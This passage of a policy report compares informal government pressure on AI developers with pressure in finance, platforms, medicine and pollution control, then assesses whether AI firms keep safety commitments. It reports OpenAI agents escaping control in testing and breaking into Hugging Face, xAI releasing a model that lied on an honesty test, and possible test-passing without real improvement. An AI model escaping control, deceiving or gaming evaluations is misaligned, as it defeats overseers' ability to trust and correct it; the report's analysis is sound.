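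According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, Bonta did not get the information he needed from the memorandum's regular meetings, where OpenAI was supposed to keep his office informed. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. The court has not yet decided the case. Bonta could sue because the memorandum left his other legal powers intact.

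### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict access to its service.

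Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers. This was the main change before Ofcom opened a formal investigation, but it was weak because subscribers could still make the images and the separate Grok app remained available.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the weekend before Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced another investigation, and X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on its platform to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, so those proceedings cannot explain this change or the earlier one.

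X therefore made its larger concession after regulators had taken formal steps. The timing suggests that those steps mattered, but X also faced public anger and a British government promise to bring a new criminal offence into force. The fix was incomplete, and Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in the following weeks, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Ofcom also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of how the Act treats chatbots.

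### China's regulatory interviews

Chinese officials often summon a company's managers to a *yuetan*, usually translated as a regulatory interview, where the officials explain what they think is wrong and tell the company to correct it. Several laws provide for these interviews, though they sound informal. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets officials at provincial level or above summon the head of a network operator when they find a serious security risk. The operator must then take the measures they require. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2015 for online news services list grounds for an interview, provide for penalties if a service does not correct the problem, and allow the agency to publicise the meeting.

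An early AI case concerned Zao, an app that put users' faces on film actors' bodies. It became very popular within days of its release at the end of August 2019. Users complained that its terms gave the company sweeping, permanent rights over their images, and the company revised the terms. On 3 September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology interviewed managers from Momo, the company behind the app. The ministry announced that it had told Momo to review its practices, correct its user agreement and collect personal data lawfully.

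The best-known change came before the interview, so public anger was probably a major cause, though the company may also have expected officials to step in. The ministry's instructions were closer to ordinary enforcement than to informal pressure, because Momo could not lawfully ignore a demand to obey data law. But officials could use the same meeting to ask for more than the law required, as in the EU's compliance dialogues.

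### How the cases compare

| Case | Known legal standard | Public statement of the outcome | Route to a binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | GDPR, including impact assessments | A spokesman's summary of the changes | An order from the Irish commission, open to appeal |
| Meta's training | GDPR, with general criteria on AI from December 2024 | A detailed list of changes but no finding of compliance | The same, plus court cases by outside groups |
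| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR | A published order and list of required changes | The authority started with an order |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity and nonprofit law, with no test for a safe model | A full signed agreement in California and a list of terms in Delaware | The San Francisco court for the Californian agreement |
| Grok's images | Online Safety Act in Britain, with a gap for standalone chatbots | Announcements by Ofcom and X | An Ofcom decision or a court order |
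| Zao | Cybersecurity and data law, broadly worded | A short ministry notice | Penalties if the company does not correct the problem |

A known standard helped most when a regulator wanted something the law described clearly, such as an impact assessment, and less when the question was new. Meta and the Irish commission needed the European board's opinion because the GDPR does not mention AI training. Bonta and Jennings had good grounds under charity law to protect a safety committee, but that law gave them no way to judge the committee's decisions.

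Regulators' public statements vary more than their powers do, and having statutory powers does not guarantee disclosure. The Irish commission had the same legal authority over Bard and Meta, yet it explained far more about Meta. California published an entire agreement, which critics have checked clause by clause.

Being able to seek a binding decision mattered most when the first agreement proved inadequate. Ireland could open an inquiry into PaLM 2 after Bard's launch, and Bonta could sue OpenAI a year after declining to oppose its restructuring. In the GPT-5.6 case, by contrast, officials named no legal standard for the model to meet, published no findings and made no formal decision that OpenAI could appeal.

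## What informal pressure has achieved in online platforms, finance, medicine and pollution control

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has shown whether they prevented any harm. Officials have made informal requests in other industries for much longer, so researchers have had time to collect data on the results.

### Agreement, conduct and harm

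A request can succeed in three senses: the company agrees to it, the company changes its conduct, and the change reduces the harm that worried officials. For example, X changed its conduct when it first limited Grok's image tool, but paying subscribers could still make the images officials objected to.

Agreement is the easiest to observe because someone usually announces it. Observing conduct requires testing the companies or collecting their records. Harm is the hardest to assess because it depends on many things besides the companies' conduct and can take years to appear.

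Even if conduct improves, the request may not be the reason. Nobody can observe what would have happened if officials had not asked (the *counterfactual*), so researchers estimate it, usually by comparing companies that went along with a request to similar ones that did not.

Suppose factories that join a voluntary programme cut their pollution by 50%, while similar factories outside it cut theirs by 40%. The programme's effect looks like 10 percentage points, not 50. The true effect may be smaller, because a programme appeals most to companies that were already doing what it requires. It may also be larger, if the programme prompted some outside factories to cut their pollution too.

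### The EU code on hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission on a code of conduct against illegal hate speech. They promised to review most reports of such speech within 24 hours and remove the content if necessary. Fortune's *The EU Is Warning American Tech Giants to Crack Down* (2016) reported that the code largely continued what the companies already did, such as training staff to handle reports.

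The Commission used civil-society groups to test the platforms' conduct. For about six weeks, the groups reported posts they considered illegal, at first posing as ordinary users, and recorded what the platforms did. In the first round, 12 groups in nine countries sent 600 reports. The platforms reviewed only 40% of the reports within 24 hours and removed 28% of the posts, according to the European Commission's *Fighting illegal online hate speech* (2016).

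That month Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner, warned the companies that they would have to act quickly to avoid legislation. Their results improved. By January 2018 a law had become less likely, as Agence Europe's *Online hate speech, less likelihood of EU rules for Internet giants* reported.

The 2019 figures below come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019), and the 2020 to 2022 figures come from its *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). The latest figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

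| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| 2026 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

In 2022 each of the main platforms still reviewed more than half of its reports within a day, as the companies had promised. But they were much slower than in 2020, and only TikTok had improved since 2021. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing the latest round with earlier ones, so the last row can't show whether the decline has continued.

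A higher removal rate is not always better, since some reported posts may be lawful. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the groups on 15.5% of the posts they reported to it.

More seriously, the platforms could tell when the groups were testing them. The Commission told them roughly when each round would take place, and they would have noticed the sudden burst of reports anyway. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) quotes an interviewee who said of the companies' staff that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the tests.

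Some of the groups therefore ran their own rounds without telling the platforms. With few exceptions, the platforms removed a larger share of reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds than during the unannounced ones. When a larger group of organisations tested the platforms continuously in 2023 and 2024, most platforms fell well short of the code. So the official figures probably overstate how well the platforms complied for most of the year.

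These companies also faced pressure outside the code. In 2015 Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, asked them to enforce existing laws against hate speech. He considered their response inadequate, and Germany passed a law, the NetzDG, that from January 2018 allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. The platforms' best results under the EU code came after that date. By then Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content worldwide, and nobody knows how many it would have employed for the voluntary code alone.

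The best evidence on harm concerns the German law. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used software to score how offensive tweets about refugees were. They compared the quarter of users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with everyone else. After the law took effect, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 19% relative to the earlier average.

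Attacks on refugees fell more in municipalities where the far-right party AfD had more Facebook followers per head, by an extra 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities) in followers per head. A separate comparison of Germany with other countries suggests that the law prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year.

The Commission had much weaker evidence for the voluntary code. Its 2019 assessment cites a study of about 175 prolific "haters" who posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 and only 7,400 in a later period. But some of them would probably have lost interest even without the code, and the assessment gives no comparison group.

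In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's binding law on online platforms. Seven of the 12 signatories are large enough to need a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the code. The companies had postponed regulation for several years but not avoided it.

### Bank dividends during the pandemic

On 27 March 2020, as Covid-19 shut down much of Europe's economy, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the large banks it supervises not to pay dividends until at least 1 October, so that they could absorb losses and continue lending. Banks often keep paying dividends in a crisis to show investors that they are healthy. The ECB's *Recommendation of the European Central Bank of 27 March 2020* (2020) was public, so a bank could stop paying without looking weaker than its rivals.

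Most banks complied with the ECB's request. Of the 75 banks that had planned a dividend, 53 paid nothing, 11 paid the full amount and one paid more, according to slides on the policy, *Supervisory Policy Stimulus* (2023). Some would have held back anyway. According to ING's *ECB to freeze bank dividends due to Covid-19*, Santander announced three days before the request that it would combine its 2020 dividends into one payment in May 2021, and CaixaBank announced a smaller dividend the day before the request.

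A bank must have capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets adjusted for risk. If it doesn't pay out a dividend, it has more capital and so can lend more, but it may prefer to save the money. *Supervisory Policy Stimulus* (Dautovic, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) examines whether banks lent more or saved the money.

Their main difficulty was that companies suddenly needed more loans in 2020, whatever banks did about dividends, so they compared different banks' lending to the same company at the same time. If a company borrows from two banks and only one of them pays its dividend, the company's need for cash can't explain why one bank increases its lending more than the other. They also adjusted for cheap central-bank funding, government loan guarantees and payment holidays, which all encouraged lending in the same months.

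A bank's lending to companies grew by an extra 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points for each percentage point of risk-weighted assets it kept back. Banks that departed from their dividend plans kept back an average of 0.47% of risk-weighted assets, which implies about two extra points of lending growth. *A new tool in the box* (2023), the same economists' summary for the ECB, puts the effect at around 2.2 points. The effect was largest for small and medium-sized companies in the industries hit hardest by the pandemic, and the banks did not lend noticeably more to failing companies.

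The estimated effect depends heavily on the counterfactual. A study of Spanish banks found an effect several times larger, 11.9% to 14.5%, but Dautovic and colleagues suspect that it counted the effects of the governments' other support as effects of the dividend request.

Their own estimate also has a weakness, since banks chose how far to comply, and those that complied may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture. Two of the three researchers also worked at the ECB. However, the banks had drawn up their dividend plans in late 2019, before anyone could have expected the request, so the researchers had a reliable record of what each bank had intended.

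The extra lending had disappeared by the last quarter of 2020. *Systemwide Dividend Restrictions* (Ampudia, Muñoz and colleagues) found that banks had mostly postponed their dividends, not cancelled them. This was enough for an emergency measure, because the ECB needed banks to have the money in 2020 and did not need to change how they treated shareholders in ordinary years.

Some evidence suggests that banks also became safer. An earlier ECB analysis, *Evaluating the benefits of euro area dividend distribution recommendations* (Dautović, Marques and colleagues, 2021), found that banks that held back dividends set aside about 5.5% more for loan losses. Nobody can say whether any bank would otherwise have failed.

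### Selling government debt to domestic banks

Officials can also use their influence over banks to benefit the government. During the European debt crisis, several governments struggled to sell their bonds. In *The Invisible Hand*, Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019) examined whether these governments pressured domestic banks to buy them.

The researchers had no record of private conversations, so they looked for a pattern in banks' monthly purchases of government bonds. Governments have to borrow again when old bonds mature, on dates mostly set years earlier. They had more reason to pressure banks in months when a lot of debt matured, and they had more influence over domestic banks than foreign ones.

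In the countries under financial stress, domestic banks were considerably more likely than foreign banks to increase their holdings of the government's bonds in those months. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including banks gambling on risky bonds or buying them to satisfy regulations. Small banks, weak banks and banks that had received government support were the most susceptible. The working-paper version, *The invisible hand of the government* (2016), also found a stronger effect at state-owned banks.

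The pattern can't show what any official said. If the interpretation is right, though, governments got what they wanted, and the most fragile banks ended up with more of the bonds that would lose value if the government defaulted. In that case, the pressure changed the banks' conduct but probably increased the risk to the financial system.

### Antibiotics for farm animals

Farmers have long given animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. This helps resistant bacteria spread, and the same drugs may then fail to cure people. In December 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published Guidance 213, which asked drug makers to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion within three years. All 26 affected companies agreed and had made the changes by January 2017.

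The companies did this by removing growth promotion from the drugs' labels. American law does not let farmers put an antibiotic in feed for a purpose the label doesn't list, so an informal request to 26 companies produced a rule binding on every livestock farmer in the country.

Sales fell at about the same time, and in 2023 they were 37% below their 2015 peak (FDA, 2024). CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024) puts the 2023 total at 6.1 million kilograms, which implies about 9.7 million in 2015.

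A formal rule probably caused some of this decline. *VFD Summary Report 2024*, from California's agriculture department, explains that farmers need a veterinarian's written order to use certain drugs in feed. In 2015 the FDA extended this requirement to medically important drugs that farmers had been able to buy over the counter. The rule and the label changes took effect together, so national sales figures can't separate their effects. Measuring from the peak year also makes the decline look as large as possible.

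The decline has not continued. The FDA reported that antibiotic sales for livestock, after years of being fairly stable, rose by 16% in 2024 to roughly 7.1 million kilograms, still about 27% below the peak. *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026), from the American campaign group EWG, notes that meat production grew by less than 1% that year, so larger herds can't explain the increase. Sales for chickens rose by 79%, although chickens account for only 4% of the total.

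The growth-promotion labels have not come back, so the companies have apparently kept their promise. But farmers can still use many of the same drugs to prevent or treat disease, with a veterinarian's approval. Sales figures don't show why farmers bought a drug, and they are even less useful for estimating how many people caught a resistant infection as a result.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its 33/50 programme aimed for a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. More than 1,200 companies joined, and total releases reached the 50% target a year early.

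However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. The government had recently started requiring companies to publish their toxic releases, and many companies were already reducing them because of the bad publicity. A company could therefore join in 1991 and count cuts it had already made. Upcoming stricter federal air standards gave companies another reason to act early. The law also required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals anyway, because they damage the ozone layer.

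Researchers then tried to work out how much of the decline the programme had caused. Early studies compared companies that joined with companies that did not, with mixed results. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) used data on individual factories instead, because companies that joined did not necessarily enrol all their factories, and counting the factories that did nothing as participants hides some of the effect. In the factory data, participating factories cut their releases significantly faster than others between 1988 and 1995.

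So the programme probably did some good, but much less than the headline figure suggests. The measurements are also a poor guide to harm, because the EPA counted the combined weight of the 17 chemicals, and a kilogram of one can be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

It is also unclear why companies joined, since the EPA offered them little besides public recognition. Other programmes have offered more. In Mexico, a company certified as "clean" could in effect delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011). The 33/50 programme may have offered a similar benefit unofficially. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies joined partly because they expected regulators to watch them less closely, and that regulators then did so.

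Innes and Sam also found that pollution fell, so the EPA seems to have gained something in return for lighter scrutiny. But lighter scrutiny does harm if companies then become careless about other chemicals, and a count of the 17 listed ones would not show this.

### Tax-refund loans and Operation Choke Point

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises thousands of American banks, used informal pressure to end banks' lawful business in refund anticipation loans, which let taxpayers borrow against an expected tax refund. Around 2008 the FDIC began pressing banks to stop offering the loans. In 2010 FDIC staff in Washington pressured local examiners to give two of the lenders lower ratings, and by 2012 the last three banks had left the business.

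The ABA Banking Journal (2016) reported that the FDIC's inspector general later called this use of the agency's powers "aggressive and unprecedented" and found that it had imposed high costs on the banks. Some borrowers may have been better off without the loans, which were expensive, while others lost a way to get cash quickly. The FDIC did not have to settle whether borrowers were better off without the loans. If it had banned them by rule, it would have had to publish its reasons and answer objections.

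The inspector general investigated the loans as part of a wider inquiry into Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department effort to keep fraudsters out of the payments system. Critics said officials had used it to make banks drop lawful but unpopular customers, particularly payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans. The FDIC's actions are still in dispute.

Much of the argument concerns a list of "high risk" merchant types that the FDIC gave banks in 2011. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) concluded that the agency had targeted lawful industries and intended the list to influence banks' business decisions.

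The FDIC's inspector general disagreed. According to American Banker's *FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point Inconsequential, Watchdog Finds*, the office found no case, among the banks it examined, of the FDIC pressing a bank to refuse any merchant other than payday lenders. A later *Review of FDIC Supervisory Approach* (2020) ended with an "unclear understanding" of what the agency's policy on banks serving payday lenders had been.

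The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, conceded that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships with these merchants. He called this a "failure", according to American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters*, and the agency withdrew the list. Even if no official meant to cut anyone off, a bank that depended on its supervisor's goodwill had good reason to drop a customer on the list. A formal order would have stated whom it covered, but without one banks had to guess, and the safest choice was to do more than officials had asked.

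### What made companies comply

Five conditions recur in these cases: few companies, an action that officials can count, a credible threat of formal measures if informal pressure fails, published results and a short time span.

| Case | Companies | Action to count | Formal backstop | Published results | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4 at first, later 12 | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | A possible EU law | Most years, by platform | Open-ended |
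| Dividends | About 110 banks | Dividends paid | The ECB's supervisory powers | Yes | Six months at first |
| Government debt | Domestic banks in stressed countries | Bonds bought | State support and ownership | No | Months when debt matured |
| Antibiotics | 26 drug makers | Uses on the label | The FDA's power over drug approvals | Sales, every year | Three years |
| 33/50 | More than 1,200 | Weight of chemicals released | Weak, though regulators rewarded members | Every year | Four years |
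| Refund loans | A handful of banks | Loans offered | Supervisory ratings | Only after an investigation | About four years |

No case proves that any one condition is necessary, and the 33/50 programme seems to have had some effect despite its size and weak backstop. Researchers also tend to study requests that left good data, so countable actions are overrepresented in the evidence.

The same conditions also help officials get harmful or unjustified requests accepted. The FDIC had few banks to persuade, could easily see whether each still offered refund loans, and controlled ratings that the banks cared about. The main difference from the dividend case is that the ECB published its request and reasons, while the FDIC worked privately through examiners. Published results therefore matter more for judging whether a request did any good than for getting companies to agree.

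### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition. In August 2026 the White House could present its framework to the leading American developers in a single meeting. By 2019 the platforms in the hate-speech code covered 96% of the European market, according to the Commission, so users had few alternatives. The August framework has a larger gap, since it reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If a Chinese open-weight model becomes as good at hacking as an American model that officials have delayed, attackers could use the Chinese model instead of waiting.

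Officials can measure the results of some requests but not others. They could check how many companies had access to GPT-5.6 and when OpenAI released it, just as the ECB could see who had paid a dividend. They can't measure safety this way, so they may concentrate on whatever they can measure, as the Commission did with review times.

Testing also has a problem seen under the hate-speech code, where the platforms did better when they knew someone was watching. An AI developer knows which model it has given to the government and when the review will end. To find out whether its safeguards stay as strong, officials would need to test the public version after the review, without warning and from ordinary accounts.

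The export order against Anthropic made the American backstop highly credible, but that backstop is much cruder than bank supervisors' powers. The ECB can question a bank, demand more capital or restrict its payouts, and it deals with the bank continuously, even when there is no dispute. UK AISI relies on developers' consent and has almost no backstop.

Informal oversight of frontier AI does worst at publishing results. Officials kept the August framework and their findings on GPT-5.6 private, whereas anyone could look up how quickly Facebook reviewed reports in 2019 or how many kilograms of antibiotics drug makers sold. Officials could publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how many flaws developers fixed as a result of the review, without revealing their hacking tests.

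Even those figures would not show what would have happened without the requests. The dividend study could estimate this because the ECB had recorded each bank's plans from before the request. For GPT-5.6, the only public evidence that OpenAI had been planning an open launch is Altman's statement, made after officials had intervened. If developers gave the government a dated release plan before each review began, researchers could later compare the plan with what happened. They would also need to know what the delay achieved, such as how many vulnerabilities the first 20 companies repaired before everyone else got the model.

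The limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted even less time than the ECB's request. A short delay can be worthwhile if someone uses the time, as banks used their undistributed dividends to lend. One official said the reason for locking down Anthropic's models was to strengthen the government's own systems. That task has a natural end, and officials could check whether they had reached it.

Much of what officials want from AI developers is ongoing work. A developer has to search for new jailbreaks, update its safeguards and watch for suspicious customers for as long as it offers a model. Drug makers, by contrast, could remove growth promotion from a label once, and the law then kept farmers from using the drug that way. The developer's work is closer to reviewing hate speech, where platforms improved for about four years and then became slower, although their promise stayed the same.

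## Whether AI companies keep the safety commitments they make under pressure

A company that makes a safety promise has to spend resources on keeping it with every new model. Meanwhile, the officials who asked for it may leave office, and rivals that promised nothing may catch up. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has kept the promise, because it was vague or nobody measured the result. Many commitments also refer to a safety policy that the company wrote and can rewrite.

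### A promise with a number in it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and a fuller one in August to meet its commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. The draft consisted largely of placeholders. The August policy barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, according to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A week after publishing that policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

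Outsiders could spot the problem because xAI's policy specified a test, a numerical threshold and a consequence. If xAI had promised to release only "sufficiently honest" models, people would have disputed whether the same score broke that promise.

xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. The wording of xAI's policy also left the company room not to use its thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the policy as setting out thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

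A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit may have led xAI to make its model more honest, or only to make it pass the test.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws, and looked for answers in the companies' public documents. Two researchers independently scored every company. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous, and the whole team settled those cases.

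The companies satisfied an average of 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. If so, the promises caused less of the good behaviour than the scores suggest.

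Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. However, the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that does not disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, therefore gets the same score as a company with none. Secrecy explains only part of the result, since at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security measures.

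Other scores are too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% therefore measures documented effort, and actual compliance could be higher or lower.

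In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, but Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since agreed to government testing too. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to describe how they protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). However, the law does not cover most of the 16 companies, because they are not frontier developers.

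### Who published a framework after Seoul

One of the Seoul promises was that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20.

Six of the others had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. The total was still 12 in March 2026, when Williams and Freund reviewed the newest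 framework in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

In Seoul, the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't bring its risks below their thresholds, but not all of the frameworks they published included this central promise. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural for such a young field. They were more troubled that the commitments were often worded too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

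### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In September 2024 Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a safety report with each major new system, according to *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report.

Anyone could use the model for free, and Google said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had apparently broken its promises from 2023 and 2024. Google's head of product for Gemini had said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Google published a short report about a month after the release and what appeared to be a longer one in late June.

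In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI (2025) published. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI had been one of the model's testers. But the company said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

The Seoul commitments call for risk assessments before a company deploys a model, so the dispute depended partly on when deployment begins. The lawmakers asked Google for a clear definition of deployment and a timetable for future reports. No one was responsible for ruling on the question, but on an ordinary reading, a company has deployed a model once the public can use it, and calling the release experimental does not make it less risky.

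OpenAI justified publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, Fortune reported. This defence was stronger than Google's, since the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the update ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects the public had been using this new model since the Deep Think update.

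### How companies have rewritten their promises

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy listed capability levels and the protections each would require, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. On 24 February 2026, the company published a third version without that promise.

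Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor cites an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because reaching a threshold could force a ruinous pause.

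The new version also weakened a promise about security. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by governments, and it no longer promises to do so alone. But it kept its existing protections and promised to publish an assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause was likely, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its protections if rivals didn't match them. They also prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

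In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for reducing risks but reserved the right to adjust them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI began rewriting the framework and introduced stronger monitoring throughout development.

That summer OpenAI also kept a safety commitment even though doing so delayed its training. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level of risk. When the company decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, it paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the rollout began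 two days later. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so outsiders can see that the company acted but can't tell whether it did enough.

### Whether pressure or precise wording makes the difference

Companies may neglect a promise because officials stop pressing them, or because its terms are too vague to hold them to. If vague terms were the main cause, companies would keep their clearest promises most reliably.

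| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report what new models can do | Yes | All 16 White House signatories did |
| Pay outsiders who find flaws | Yes | Average score of 34%, with eight companies at zero |
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories had done so by December 2025 |
| Release no model that lies more than half the time on a test | Yes, apart from which models it covers | xAI released one a week later |
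| Pause if protections aren't ready | Partly | Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Hardly | Two of the 16 White House signatories showed that they had |

Companies broke several clear promises. The only one they all kept was to report what their models can do, which also helps them sell the models. xAI's breach was easy to see because its promise was worded precisely, but the precise wording gave the company little reason to keep the promise.

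There is somewhat better evidence that companies respond to continuing pressure. Google and Microsoft gave the government access for testing after Mythos alarmed the White House. OpenAI announced its new safety measures on 18 August 2026, two weeks after the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to it about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and it had strong reasons of its own to prevent another.

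Yet by December 2024, while the administration that had requested the commitments was still in office, most companies had shown no evidence of securing their model weights. Wang and colleagues note that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Officials could hardly press a company over a failure they hadn't noticed, so pressure probably works best when promises are also precise enough to check.

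Both explanations leave out what a company could lose by keeping a promise. A developer that keeps a promise to pause could lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic dropped its promise even though campaigners were watching closely. Under the compliance condition, a company keeps such a promise only if it expects to lose more by breaking it. A developer that can lawfully rewrite its policy risks mainly its reputation by doing so.

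### How a promise becomes enforceable

A company can put a promise into a written agreement with someone who will check it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Written protocols cover access, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. This is much firmer than the 2023 promise of outside testing, which named no testers. But OpenAI still chooses whom to invite, and the public generally can't enforce an agreement between a company and its testers. California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum OpenAI signed over its restructuring, because the state is a party to it.

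Consumer law can also make a public promise enforceable. American law forbids companies to mislead their customers, so a false statement about safety can be illegal even if the company made it voluntarily. Miller reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that OpenAI had not kept its reporting commitments. Vague wording is a serious obstacle to such complaints because a regulator has to show that a statement was false or misleading. Anthropic says the goals in its new safety roadmap are "no hard commitments", which would make it hard to treat a missed goal as deception.

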